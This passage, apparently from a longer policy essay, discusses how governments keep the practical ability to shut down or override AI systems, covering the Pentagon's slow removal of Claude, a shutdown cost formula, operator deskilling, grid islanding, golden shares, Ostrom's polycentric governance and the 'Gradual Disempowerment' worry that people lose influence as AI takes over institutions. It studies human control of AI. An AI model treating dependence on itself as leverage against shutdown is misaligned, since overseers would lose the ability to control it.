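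The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows how dependence on an AI system can delay its removal. When President Trump banned Anthropic's products in February, he told most agencies to stop using them immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because its military platforms relied on them, PBS reported. The removal order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Within days, a memo allowed exemptions from the six-month deadline for critical work that had no viable alternative (Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026)).

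Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times found that some military users stalled in the hope that the dispute would end, and contractors warned that recertifying systems could take months. On 11 September, more than six months after the ban, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) still described the move as unfinished, even though other suppliers were ready to replace the model. By contrast, the government could take a model from the public in an evening.

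An official who weighs the costs should switch a model off only if

p × H > c × t

where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm that switching off would prevent, c is the daily cost of doing without the model, and t is the number of days. Suppose the harm would be $100 billion and the model stays off for 19 days, as Fable did.

| Situation | Daily cost | How likely the danger must be |
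|---|---|---|
| Customers can use other models | $0.1 billion | 1.9% |
| Grids, ports and payments depend on the model | $5 billion | 95% |
| They depend on it, but people can keep four-fifths of the service going without it | $1 billion | 19% |

The figures are invented, but they show how a government could keep the same legal power and lose most of its ability to use it, and how a working fallback can restore much of that ability.

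A fallback doesn't help if the government can't reach the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. An order like the one in June would then achieve very little.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People are the obvious fallback, but they get worse at a job they no longer do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But people's attention to a display on which little happens lapses after about half an hour. Taking over requires skill that comes from practice, which automation has removed. Because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, they may need more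 skill than the people who used to do the whole job by hand.

Bainbridge warned that the first years of automation are misleading because the operators still remember how to work manually. Problems arise when successors without that experience replace them. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training. For example, if a control room has to switch to manual operation once every ten years on average, an operator who has worked there for two years has an 82% chance of never having seen this.

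Doctors may lose skills much faster than that. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% during the three months after. The patients or the workload may have changed too, so the AI might not account for the whole drop.

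Some skills last better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If grid operators are similar, a drill would need to test whether they can work out which switches to open without the software's help, rather than give them a list to follow.

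Good training takes a lot of time. Operators of American nuclear reactors typically spend about one week in every five or six on training, much of it in simulators. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend substantial investment in simulators and exercises for other infrastructure. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, criticize AI laws for assuming that people already know how to oversee AI, and propose teaching it from school onwards. They offer a theory but no evidence yet that such teaching works.

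Training doesn't give staff a say over goals. The grid operator could restore the region's supply by hand and still have no influence over the 20-year plan. But her skill makes it easier for a government to switch off the software and for her colleagues to refuse to work with it.

### Regions that can run alone

Until February 2025, controllers in Moscow regulated the frequency of the grid that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used. On 8 February the three countries disconnected from it, ran their own grid for about a day, and then joined the grid used by the rest of the European Union. Lithuania had rehearsed in 2023 by running alone for several hours. The project cost about €1.6 billion, mostly paid by the EU, and moved the Baltic countries from one larger system to another whose rules they help to write.

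Texas also keeps its grid largely separate from its neighbours', which lets it avoid most federal regulation. The separation did serious harm in February 2021, when a winter storm shut down power stations and Texas could import little electricity. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. A region gets most of the benefit of separation with less risk if it normally shares a large grid but can disconnect from it.

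### Time to object

A slow point is a deliberate wait before a decision takes effect, such as the trading halts that exchanges impose after prices fall sharply. It doesn't give anyone the power to block the decision. It does little harm in long-term planning, where a month hardly matters, but it would be disastrous in voltage control.

American arms sales show the limits of a mandatory waiting period. Since 1976, the president has had to notify Congress, usually 30 days in advance, of most large sales to foreign governments. Through 2024, Congress had never blocked one by law. In 2019, the president declared an emergency to skip the wait for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, then vetoed the resolutions both houses passed against them. The waiting period has some effect, since presidents have sometimes changed a sale after members of Congress objected privately, but it would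 matter much more if sales needed Congress's approval.

### Owning the machines

People who own a system can keep the right to set its goals even if they do none of the work. A government can do this with very little money invested in a company. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president, but not the steelworkers, veto decisions such as closing plants. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto. Golden shares could similarly protect a port's spare capacity or a grid's manual controls.

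Ownership that only pays people an income protects them less than ownership that also gives them control. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money, which cut the payment from roughly $2,000 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Kulveit and colleagues see a more general danger in redistributing income from AI, because a government that hands it out gains leverage over the people who receive it. Redistribution may be necessary, but it makes people more dependent on keeping control of the state.

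### Ostrom's groundwater

Local bodies can also act together. Suppose planners can choose between five routes for a power line, each crossing four towns. If one town refuses, the planners pick another route. But five towns, one on each route, could together block the line or demand a different plan. The towns that voted on data centres in November each acted alone, which left developers free to try the next county.

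The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people cooperate in such situations without a single authority over them. She called an arrangement polycentric if it had many decision-making centres that were formally independent but took account of one another. One of her main cases was groundwater near Los Angeles. By the 1940s, cities, companies and farms were pumping water out faster than it was replaced, and seawater was entering wells near the coast. Anyone who cut back alone left more for the neighbours to pump, so individual restraint did little to reduce the total.

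The users of each basin went to court and negotiated a limit there. An official measured everyone's pumping and published the results. In 1959, voters near the coast created a district that taxes pumping to pay for replacement water. No single body manages all of this, and it still works. Ostrom set out eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet in *Governing the Commons* (1990):

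1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users or answer to users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
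8. In large systems, small bodies sit within larger ones.

In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and found these conditions well supported, although most concerned resources such as forests, fisheries and irrigation. A continental grid could meet many of them. The third and fourth look hardest, because towns can't change rules that only software can interpret, or monitor a network if only its operator has the data. Agreement can also be slow. The users of one basin near Los Angeles first went to court in 1945 and got a final judgment in 1961. If every town has to consent, the last one can demand a large payment, so a federation usually needs some form of majority rule.

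### A fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply polycentric governance to AI. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They claim that these systems now exercise power of their own, but not that they are conscious or have rights. They distinguish five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and propose a federal structure in which the four actors check one another.

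Ostrom looked for what lasting arrangements had in common, while Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe their arguments as largely conceptual and assume a liberal democracy with a market economy. The groundwater users also had bargaining power because they held legal rights to water and could sue one another. If AI does most of the work, the people may have little to check the other three actors with except votes and rights that the state upholds. Counting the people as one of four actors doesn't give them more power, so this proposal depends on the other arrangements.

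*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes to register each AI agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, and to make the agent's authority revocable. This seems better suited to keeping people in charge, because a responsible owner can't blame a fourth actor. But it doesn't determine who the owners are, and it wouldn't cover unregistered agents.

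### Delegates that speak for people

An AI delegate could read every plan, follow every negotiation and argue for the person it represents, which might let people keep up with automated institutions. Some evidence suggests that AI can help people agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions. Participants preferred the AI's statements of the group's shared view to human mediators' statements 56% of the time. With help like this, 20 towns might find a common position in weeks instead of years.

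The planners could still ignore a delegate if the person it represents has nothing to bargain with. That person must also be able to dismiss the delegate and choose another, or the company that makes it will gain much of the influence the delegate was meant to protect.

### Kulveit and colleagues' missing plan

Kulveit and colleagues recommend several of these measures in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They want to measure human influence, require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and restrict what AI may own. They also suggest faster democratic processes, AI delegates and institutions that would keep working for people who are no longer needed.

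They expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that accepts the cost alone may fall behind countries that don't. This problem is less serious for cheap measures, such as a month's wait before approving a 50-year power line, than for keeping thousands of people in practice at jobs that machines do better.

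More direct democracy wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, because AI could influence what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a compelling vision of how to build very capable AI into society while people keep meaningful influence. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would study people, institutions and many AI systems together. In the imagined region, testing each program separately might show that it followed instructions, even if the programs together were changing the region in ways its residents didn't want.
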